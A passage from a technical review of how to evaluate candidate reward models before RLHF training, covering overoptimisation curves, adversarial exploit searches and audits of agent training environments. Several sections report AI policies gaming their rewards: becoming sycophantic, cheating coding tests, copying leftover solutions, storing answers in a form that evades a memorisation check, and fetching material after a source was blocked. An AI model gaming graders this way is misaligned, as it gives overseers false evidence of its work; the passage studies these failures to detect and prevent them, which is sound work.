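| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at about n = 150 and is nearly flat around that point. Between n = 64 and n = 1,000 the gain varies by no more than 0.05, and with 500 prompts the standard error of an average could be almost that large. So a small rehearsal can show that quality has levelled off, but usually not where the decline starts.

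Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The rehearsal doesn't show how much divergence is safe in a training run. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods on this measure. With the length bonus, for example, a trained policy that writes three padded answers for every A has a divergence of about 11 nats. The formula gives the same figure for best-of-200,000, but a group of that size would contain the padded answer for only about 5% of prompts.

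Comparing the methods at the same candidate score worked better, though not perfectly. PPO started with a larger gap between the candidate and gold rewards but reached a higher peak in the gold reward. A developer could record the candidate score at which the judge's average levelled off in the rehearsal, and inspect the policy closely when training reaches that score.

The shape of the judge's curve also helps identify the kind of error. If the candidate's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a fixed share of every gain in the score is real. That share is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance, quality rises by 0.75 points for each point of candidate score, however strong the selection. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute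 the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on labelled comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length, a well-known bias, during training changed the trade-off between drift and quality. It didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the biases that remain after such a correction may still be harmful.

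Gao and colleagues cautioned that the trends in their curves might break once models could manipulate the reward deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do. Their gold reward and candidates were also similar networks, so they may share errors that people would notice.

### Steering the search with the reward itself

Random sampling finds an exploit only as often as the policy produces it. A directed search uses the candidate reward function's scores to decide where to look next.

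Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for bad outputs with high scores one token at a time. They started with a policy trained on reversed preferences so that it would give bad answers. At each step they considered only its most probable next tokens, and chose among them by the reward model's score and the token's probability. Considering only probable tokens keeps the answer bad and readable, while the score pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. They also ran the search the other way, to find good answers that score too low.

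They tested reward models on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to confirm that the outputs were good or bad. The guided search was clearly better than random edits and prompts based on known attributes at finding good answers with low scores. The simpler methods worked about as well as the guided search at finding bad answers with high scores. Since a policy would exploit those bad answers, it makes sense to try the simpler methods first.

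Pathmanathan and Huang then added the failures to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the reward model. The new model was more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters. Retraining preserved its accuracy on ordinary pairs and the quality of policies trained with it.

A more thorough search trains a whole policy to find exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the hacker, to score high on a fixed reward model. A second network, the auditor, learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The hacker loses reward when the auditor detects an exploit, so it has to keep finding less obvious ones.

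Beigi and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs. Separately, they kept the original reward model but multiplied each score by the auditor's confidence that the output was genuine. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in three experiments on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), answer length, and programming tasks where the policy could cheat the tests.

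| Policy | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO on the original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO on the retrained reward | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
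| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the exploits removed about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in cheating. A developer who finds exploits and patches the reward should therefore search again before trusting the patched reward. The auditor did better on every measure, but the policy still cheated almost five times as often as before training.

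Multiplying the reward by the auditor's confidence can backfire when rewards are negative. If a flagged output scores −4 and the auditor's confidence is 0.1, the product is −0.4, so flagging the output improves its score. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores normally changes nothing, but here it determines whether the multiplication lowers or raises an exploit's score.

Exploits also carried over between tasks. A hacker trained only to cheat on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for that. An auditor trained on one task likewise helped on the others. Searching on one type of prompt can therefore give some warning of exploits on others, but the search requires its own reinforcement learning run. For a large policy, this is practical only if a smaller model can be used as the hacker, and a smaller model may miss exploits that the large one would find.

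### Auditing task environments

Much current training takes place in environments where an agent receives a task, works with files and tools, and submits a result to an automatic grader. The candidate reward then depends on the environment as well as the scoring function. If the agent can find the solution in a leftover file, even a perfect set of tests will reward copying it instead of solving the task.

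Xiaomi describes a detailed screen of this kind in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two large models trained mainly as agents. An agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent judged the attempts against the task description. The tests might be incomplete if a submission passed but the auditor thought it wrong, or too strict if a submission failed but looked correct. When a task had a known solution, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times before and after applying it, to find graders that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

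A separate agent then tried to earn the reward without doing the work. Xiaomi gave it examples of exploits from earlier experiments and told it to look for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the existing cleanup did not cover. Xiaomi closed these and reran the agent, repeating the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

Xiaomi kept auditing after training began. A grader set the reward of confirmed cheating to zero, and the share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout the run for both models. This low rate is a good result, but it can't all be attributed to the screen, because the zero reward also discouraged cheating. The figure also leaves out any cheating that the grader missed. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 2% rate would still mean about 500 confirmed cases per step.

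In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for suspicious commands, unusually high scores and large clusters of identical scores.

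These are the reward problems they fixed. An environment can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback to the agent contained part of the reference answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent could pass off existing software as its own work | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from its surroundings | 14 |
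| The reward favoured passive or pointless behaviour | 11 |
| A submission could store the answers to public test cases | 2 |

Many of the other fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks and grading errors, so 305 is not a count of exploits.

Some of these problems are easy to find before training. In one environment, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues recommend submitting trivial answers (empty, constant, always failing) to every grader and requiring that they score near zero. Random guesses are worth testing too. One grader multiplied the success rate on valid cases by the success rate on invalid cases. A constant answer scored 0 × 1 = 0, but a coin flip scored 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, the coin flip scored about eight times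 as much as a partial but genuine solution. Adding the two rates and subtracting one gives both the constant answer and the coin flip a score of zero.

Other problems got past a check meant to catch them. One environment asked agents to write a compiler, then tried to detect stored answers by re-grading each submission on copies of the test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent stored answers in a form that ignored both, so its submission matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. With deeper alterations, the stored answers failed 98.6% of the time.

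Blocking one way of cheating often led to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from one set of programming tasks, 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched material from the project's public site instead. These sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Zarov and colleagues used Xiaomi's published environments, among others. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, the finished solution was still in the agent's workspace. Xiaomi may have prepared the published tasks differently from the ones it trained on, so this doesn't prove that its own screen failed. But anyone who downloads an environment should repeat the search on the copy they will use.

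### Why one clean search is not enough

A search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on how often that searcher succeeds. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no exploit, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000 (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a training step with 25,000 attempts would contain about 25 exploits.

GRPO then amplifies these exploits, and a rare one spreads fastest on tasks that the policy can't yet solve without cheating. If one of 16 attempts earns the reward by cheating and the other 15 fail, the cheating attempt gets a weight of +3.87 in the update. Each success would get a weight of only +1 if half of the group had succeeded.

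The policy also improves during training, so it can come to cheat successfully far more often than the search measured. Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", since many types of problem first appeared in its attempts and not in code review. The policy made vastly more attempts than any reviewer could, so their results don't show whether it found these problems through skill or through the number of attempts.

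This differs from an early result by Gao and colleagues, who found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. They tested only those two sizes, on single answers to prompts. An agent that can run commands and inspect files has many more ways to use extra ability to get undeserved reward.

A developer should repeat the search with partly trained versions of the policy and keep every exploit found as a test for later versions of the environment. The tests should also include known good solutions, because a fix can stop the reward function from scoring honest work correctly. In 23 environments, Zarov and colleagues had to correct problems such as safeguards that blocked legitimate work or graders that hid results. They also warn that a failing environment can give false zeros, which the policy learns from as if its approach had been wrong.

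## Whether agreement and accuracy predict the trained model's quality

Each of these checks can expose a fault in a candidate reward, but the candidate that does best on them may not train the best policy. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy and agreement, which researchers can compute for any public reward model without training a policy. The training test in *ALaRM* was too small to settle the question. Larger studies have reported correlations ranging from strongly positive to negative.

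### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these studies. They collected about 112,000 comparisons from public datasets and made ten versions of the training data, reversing a different share of the labels in each. They trained a reward model on each version, always starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs of candidate and gold reward.

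They also optimised a policy on each reward model in two ways, again starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first was best-of-n with n = 1,280, which meant scoring about 35 million outputs. The second was PPO without a drift penalty.

Their measure of success is the normalised drop ratio. If G is a policy's average gold reward, the ratio is

(G after training on the candidate − G before) / (G after training on the gold reward − G before)

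A ratio of 1 means that training on the candidate reward improved the policy as much as training on the gold reward did. If the initial policy averages 2.0, and training raises the average to 5.0 with the gold reward and 4.4 with the candidate, the ratio is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. A ratio of 0 means that training on the candidate brought no improvement, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse. The ratio can exceed 1 because the policy trained on the gold reward under the same settings may not be the best possible.

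With a gold reward supplying the labels, accuracy is simply one minus inconsistency, so the study tests the agreement check too. This is how accuracy on the prompts and responses in RewardBench related to the ratio:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

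The last row scores the method of picking the most accurate candidate. The score would be 1 if that candidate always trained the best of the nine policies and 0.5 if it always trained the second best. A random pick would average 0.31. Picking by accuracy is clearly better than chance, but it often misses the best candidate. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses.

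These conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, since the candidates shared an architecture and differed only in label noise. In a further test with best-of-n, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, and the correlation was much lower than when they varied the size of the reward model. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy to be told apart by it.

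### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on several kinds of pairs and found no consistent advantage in using the policy's own outputs. For best-of-n, accuracy on outputs from the policy, Llama-3-8B, had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratio, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for outputs from three other models and 0.75 for the original RewardBench responses. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own outputs had the highest correlation, at 0.65 against 0.53 to 0.61, but the lead over most of the alternatives was within the variation between test sets.

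The quality of the outputs in each pair mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling output with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good output with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so the candidate's ability to distinguish the best outputs from good ones matters more. Pairs of ordinary samples rarely test this, so a developer preparing for a long training run should include some unusually good outputs, such as those selected with best-of-n.

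The choice of prompts also had different effects under the two methods. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other categories. With PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one type of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others. The PPO correlation also weakened steadily as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, which is a good reason to test on the training prompts themselves.

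They then scored five responses per prompt and compared the measures that can use all five:

| Measure | Correlation with the ratio, best-of-n | Correlation with the ratio, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Accuracy over all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Recovery | 0.666 | 0.670 |
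| Accuracy with one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Xi's lead over tau was much smaller than the variation between test sets, which was about 0.02 to 0.03 for these measures. Anyone who prefers tau because it detects a reversed sign therefore loses almost nothing by using it. Using five responses instead of two made a slightly larger difference than the choice between xi and tau.

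Calibration error measures whether score gaps match win rates, for example whether outputs that score 2 points higher win 88% of comparisons. It was nearly useless as a predictor here. This makes sense for best-of-n, because doubling every score would ruin a reward model's calibration without changing which output it selects.

For a fixed number of scored outputs, more responses per prompt usually helped more than more prompts. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of human comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes, the advantage remained for best-of-n but largely disappeared for PPO. The correlation rose towards a ceiling as test sets grew. Beyond that point, more labels won't remove the prediction errors, because they no longer come from measuring accuracy imprecisely.

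A drift penalty made PPO more predictable, but doubling the penalty didn't help further. In a separate set of runs, Spearman's correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with β = 0.05 and 0.63 with β = 0.10. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, and its correlation was 0.61 rather than 0.48, so the correlations are evidently quite uncertain.

### From accuracy to lost quality

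The noise model from the best-of-n rehearsal can also be used to estimate how much quality should be lost at a given accuracy. In this model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen and colleagues express accuracy under this model as an integral and solve it numerically. A closed form, which is not in their paper, can be derived in a few steps.

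Let ρ be the correlation between the candidate's score and true quality. For two random outputs, the gap in score and the gap in quality are also normal and also have correlation ρ. The candidate orders the outputs correctly when the two gaps have the same sign. By the arcsine law for normal variables, this happens with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and so

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

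This gives two measures of loss. The first is the share of any gain in the candidate's score that is real, which equals ρ². Wen and colleagues use this share as their degree of over-optimisation. The second is the normalised drop ratio, which compares the result with training on the gold reward and equals ρ.

For example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and selecting by the gold reward raises it by 3 points. A candidate with 75% accuracy has ρ = 0.71, and its noisier scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. Selecting equally hard by the candidate raises its score by 4.2 points. Half of that increase is noise, so quality rises by 2.1 points, 71% of the gain from the gold reward.

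| Accuracy | Share of the candidate's score gain that is real | Share of the gold reward's gain that is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 85% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% adds 25 points to the share of the gain that training keeps, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds only 10. If errors were purely random, the differences between good candidates would not matter much.

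Wen and colleagues compared the curve with their own reward models under best-of-n and found clear outliers. Quality hardly fell as selection grew stronger when the gold reward was the model trained on unaltered labels. But it declined noticeably under nearly every candidate when the gold reward was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed, including under some candidates about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise can't cause such a decline, so these candidates' errors must have been concentrated among the outputs they scored highest. Such errors barely lower accuracy because few test pairs contain those outputs, but best-of-1,280 selects almost nothing else. The curve would predict no loss for the length bonus.

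### Strong prediction for best-of-n, a plateau for PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tests. This correlation was measured on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy that had learned only from examples. They also tried stronger models, but so many of those models' responses were correct that the choice among them revealed little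 about the reward model.

Next, they trained the same model with PPO on 17 of the reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. Its average before this training was 54.1. Some reward models matched the policy, in that they started from a model in the Tulu line and their training data included the preference data whose prompts PPO used. Others did not match, either because they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training, or because they learned from preference data with other prompts.

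| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three matched, but trained on reversed labels | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine good matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but these differences had no visible effect on PPO results. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 also gave the best result with best-of-16, but training on it with PPO produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than before training. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the Llama-based reward models using a weaker drift penalty, and the gap remained.

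The starting model seems to matter in itself, since the training data can't fully explain this gap. One of the Llama-based reward models learned from the same preference data as several of the matched ones and scored about ten points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it ended three to four points lower. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank the outputs of their own base model, or of its close relatives, higher than other reward models do. The starting model therefore affects the scores, but this doesn't explain why a mismatch hurts PPO. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own line, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

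Pearson correlations calculated from the 17 published results show how much the choice of reward models affects the conclusion:

| Reward models included | Benchmark score and best-of-16 | Benchmark score and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 14, without those trained on reversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine good matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Removing three reward models that no developer would use turns a strong positive correlation with PPO results into an equally strong negative one. The negative correlation comes mostly from the Llama-based reward models, which score high but produce poor results. Among the nine good matched models, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero.

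The PPO figures also use the best checkpoint for each reward model across a range of settings. A reward that improved the policy and then made it worse would be scored at the policy's peak, so the plateau may hide differences that would appear in a run of fixed length. Switching benchmarks would not have helped. Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models on three older benchmarks, and the Llama-based models scored at or near the top on those too.

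### Nine policies judged by human votes

Wen and colleagues used reward models to judge the trained models, and Malik and colleagues used standard tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. The researchers had nine leading reward models each score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the reward model's top response as preferred and a lower-ranked response as rejected. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without generating new outputs during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models blind over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes.

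| Reward model | Average accuracy on tasks with checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
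| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on the usual scale means it would win about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Training on four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate than its 7-billion-parameter one, but the policy trained on it scored 31 points lower.

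Frick and colleagues then found that accuracy on 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot responses best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a good average is not enough because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined more than 70 combinations of measure and category, and the best of so many is likely to look better than it is. Checking the weakest category is sensible for other reasons, but the increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is not evidence for it.

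Frick and colleagues also found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but they had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for it to explain. In their study, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations predicted almost nothing. This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, but the two studies computed different things. Wen and colleagues correlated the scores of five responses to one prompt, while Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots overall and compared that ranking with the human one. A reward model can rank the chatbots correctly and still be poor at telling apart two responses from the same policy.

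The noise model's curve also shouldn't be applied directly to accuracy against human votes, because votes can be wrong. Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of the votes, which on the curve corresponds to keeping about half of the possible gain. But suppose that a quarter of the votes went to the worse response, independently of the reward model's errors. Athene-RM-70B would then have picked the better response about 83% of the time, and the curve would predict that training keeps 86% of the possible gain.

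### When moderate accuracy came out ahead

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward models train worse policies than moderately accurate ones. They used QA-Feedback, the question-answering dataset also used in *ALaRM*, and trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points.

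| Aspect | Accuracy of the candidates | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

They then used PPO to train small language models from the T5 family in three sizes, and stopped any run in which the policy drifted past a set limit. For every aspect and model size, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

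The main weakness is that the judges were also reward models, hardly more accurate than the best candidates, so a policy that really was better could easily have received a lower score. The method of comparison also makes a paradox likely to appear by chance. Chen and colleagues evaluated policies at regular intervals and looked for the best result. If 20 reward models all trained equally good policies and only noise separated the policies' scores, the most accurate reward model would come first just one time in 20.

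Chen and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. Ordinary overfitting would have lowered the reward models' accuracy on the test data, so any overfitting would have to affect outputs unlike that data. Differences in reward variance are another possible cause, though they don't explain all three cases. The most successful reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The study suggests that accuracy can fail to predict the trained model's quality, but it doesn't give developers a reason to prefer a less accurate reward.

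### What studies from 2026 add

Newer work with stronger models supports the warning and shows clearer failures. For example, in experiments by Lai, Huang and colleagues, a policy collapsed when it was trained with a judge of ordinary accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows that which reward looks better can depend on the length of training. The study compared 4-billion-parameter AI judges before and after training them to judge, using each to train a policy of the same size. Results are Elo ratings.

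| Judge | Highest rating of its policy | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only a verdict, trained | 961 | |
| Gives only a verdict, untrained | 476 | |
| Reasons first, trained | 803 | 501 |
| Reasons first, untrained | | 542 |

Training the judge clearly helped when the judge gave only a verdict. When the judge reasoned first, the trained judge's policy reached a higher peak but then declined, and by step 460 the untrained judge's policy was ahead. The ranking of these two judges therefore depends on when their policies are compared. In a separate experiment with judges saved at different points in their training, the most accurate judge again did not necessarily train the best policy.

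A theorem by Shang and colleagues helps explain why training length matters. They show that if a reward is wrong only on outputs the initial policy rarely produces, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the initial probability of those outputs must be exponentially smaller. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, but it suggests that accuracy on ordinary outputs should predict the results of short runs better than those of long ones, as Wen and colleagues found when they compared best-of-n with PPO.

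Benchmarks for particular uses may predict somewhat better than general ones, but the evidence is thin. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Judging by the published p-values, these correlations are based on only nine reward models, so swapping two models in one ranking could account for the whole difference. The best-of-n results were also scored by similarity to a counsellor's reference response, which is a weak measure of good counselling. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether rewards reflect individual users' preferences, claims to correlate much more strongly than other benchmarks with both best-of-n and PPO results.

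### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Judge of the policy | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, with different label noise | Best-of-1,280 and PPO | Another reward model | Spearman's correlation 0.75 and 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO | Standard tests | 0.87 for best-of-n, plateau for PPO |
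| Frick and colleagues | Nine leading public ones | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpoints of small reward models | PPO with a drift limit | Slightly more accurate reward models | Best results at middling accuracy |
| Lai, Huang and colleagues | Seven AI judges | Reinforcement learning | Standard tests | Correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 |

The optimisation method has the clearest effect, because two studies varied it while using the same reward models. In both, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. Best-of-n, and DPO as Frick and colleagues used it, take all their outputs from the initial policy. PPO keeps producing new outputs as it trains, so accuracy on a fixed test set becomes less informative.

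The correlation also depends on the range of reward models tested. A study that includes deliberately bad ones will find a high correlation almost regardless of the correlation among the good ones. The judge matters too, because it can miss the same errors as the candidates. All ten reward models in Wen and colleagues' study were trained from the same base model on largely the same data, so an error shared by all ten would not have changed either accuracy or the ratio. Human votes avoid that problem but add noise, and in Frick and colleagues' data, correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly after correcting for response style.

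### Choosing between two good candidates

Developers usually have to choose between two or three candidate rewards with similar scores, and rarely between a good one and a terrible one. A correlation from a broad study therefore greatly overstates how much the scores help them choose.

If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, narrowing the range of scores to a fraction u of its original standard deviation changes a correlation r to

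r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With normal variables, the arcsine law then gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is really the better one. Starting from the correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16:

| Spread of the candidates' scores | Correlation | Chance that the higher score picks the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the full study | 0.87 | 84% |
| Half | 0.66 | 73% |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 63% |
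| A tenth | 0.17 | 56% |

This is the optimistic case. For PPO, the relationship was not linear, and among the nine good matched reward models, a higher benchmark score gave no advantage.

A correlation also doesn't show how much worse the trained model would be after a wrong choice of reward model. Accuracy was equally uninformative in the next two cases, but the consequences differed. For Malik and colleagues, the worst choice among those nine reward models would have lowered the score by 1.2 points. For Lai, Huang and colleagues, choosing RRM-32B over Qwen3-14B, which was about as accurate, ruined the policy.

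A low score therefore justifies rejecting a candidate, but small differences in score are a poor basis for choosing between candidates. For reinforcement learning, a reward model's match with the policy in lineage and training prompts deserves more weight than a few points on a benchmark. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, policies trained on matched reward models scored at least three points higher than those trained on Llama-based ones, even though the matched reward models had lower benchmark scores. Choosing among the remaining candidates requires evidence about the specific rewards and policy involved, such as the behaviour-by-behaviour forecasts in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*.

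## Forecasts, short training runs and the decision to train

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* uses outputs that a policy generates before a reward change to estimate how that particular policy will respond to the new reward.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward

In the earlier four-output example, the first training step changed average quality in proportion to its covariance with the reward. The same is true of any other feature of the outputs, such as length, with the covariance computed within each prompt. If a developer switches from an old reward to a new one, the difference from continuing with the old one is therefore

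change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, new score − old score)

Early in training, κ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. If training continued until the drift penalty balanced the reward, κ would be 1/β.

In this invented example, a developer adds 0.1 points per list item to the reward, and the policy writes four outputs equally often.

| Output | List items | Words | True quality | Change in score |
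|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 180 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 160 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 280 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Covariance with the change in score | 1.0 | 17 | −0.3 | |
| Covariance divided by the feature's standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.27 | |

The edit adds reward only for list items, but the forecast is that answers will also get longer and worse, because this policy's answers with long lists are also wordier and lower in quality.

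The researchers tested the forecast on a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They made eight variants of a reward model that differed in how much they rewarded headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth, the placebo, kept the original's preferences. They computed every forecast before training, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. They then trained six partly trained policies for 200 steps with each of the nine reward models. They later repeated the test with GRPO and with three real replacements for the reward model.

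| Test | Directions forecast correctly | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Altered reward models, RLOO | 20 of 20 | 82% |
| Altered reward models, GRPO | 22 of 22 | 75% |
| Real replacements, RLOO | 7 of 7 | 66% |

The middle column counts only forecasts that had the same sign for every starting policy. The 66% is the strongest result because its value of κ came from the earlier runs, while the other two percentages use values fitted to the same runs they describe. Two altered reward models led to responses so long that 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. The researchers excluded both models under a rule set beforehand. Including them would have raised the 82% to 83%.

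A more obvious method is to delete a feature from a response and measure how far the score falls. Forecasts from this method explained only 50% of the change in the first test. They did about as well as the covariance on formatting, but explained 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Deleting headers measures their effect on the reward model's score, but doesn't capture the tendency of responses with headers to be long.

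### Why the early order can reverse

The same formula can forecast quality if the developer replaces the feature with a quality score. For this score, the researchers used the average of two stronger reward models, which they call the gold reward. They also forecast the gap between the training reward and the gold reward, which they call rent. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast and observed rankings of the six remaining variants had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for the gap and 0.89 for the gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap was −0.77.

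Thirty steps of actual training would have misled a developer just as badly, since the observed order at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the order at step 200. These are changes in the gold reward, in standard deviations, relative to the placebo for the variants and to the original reward for the replacements:

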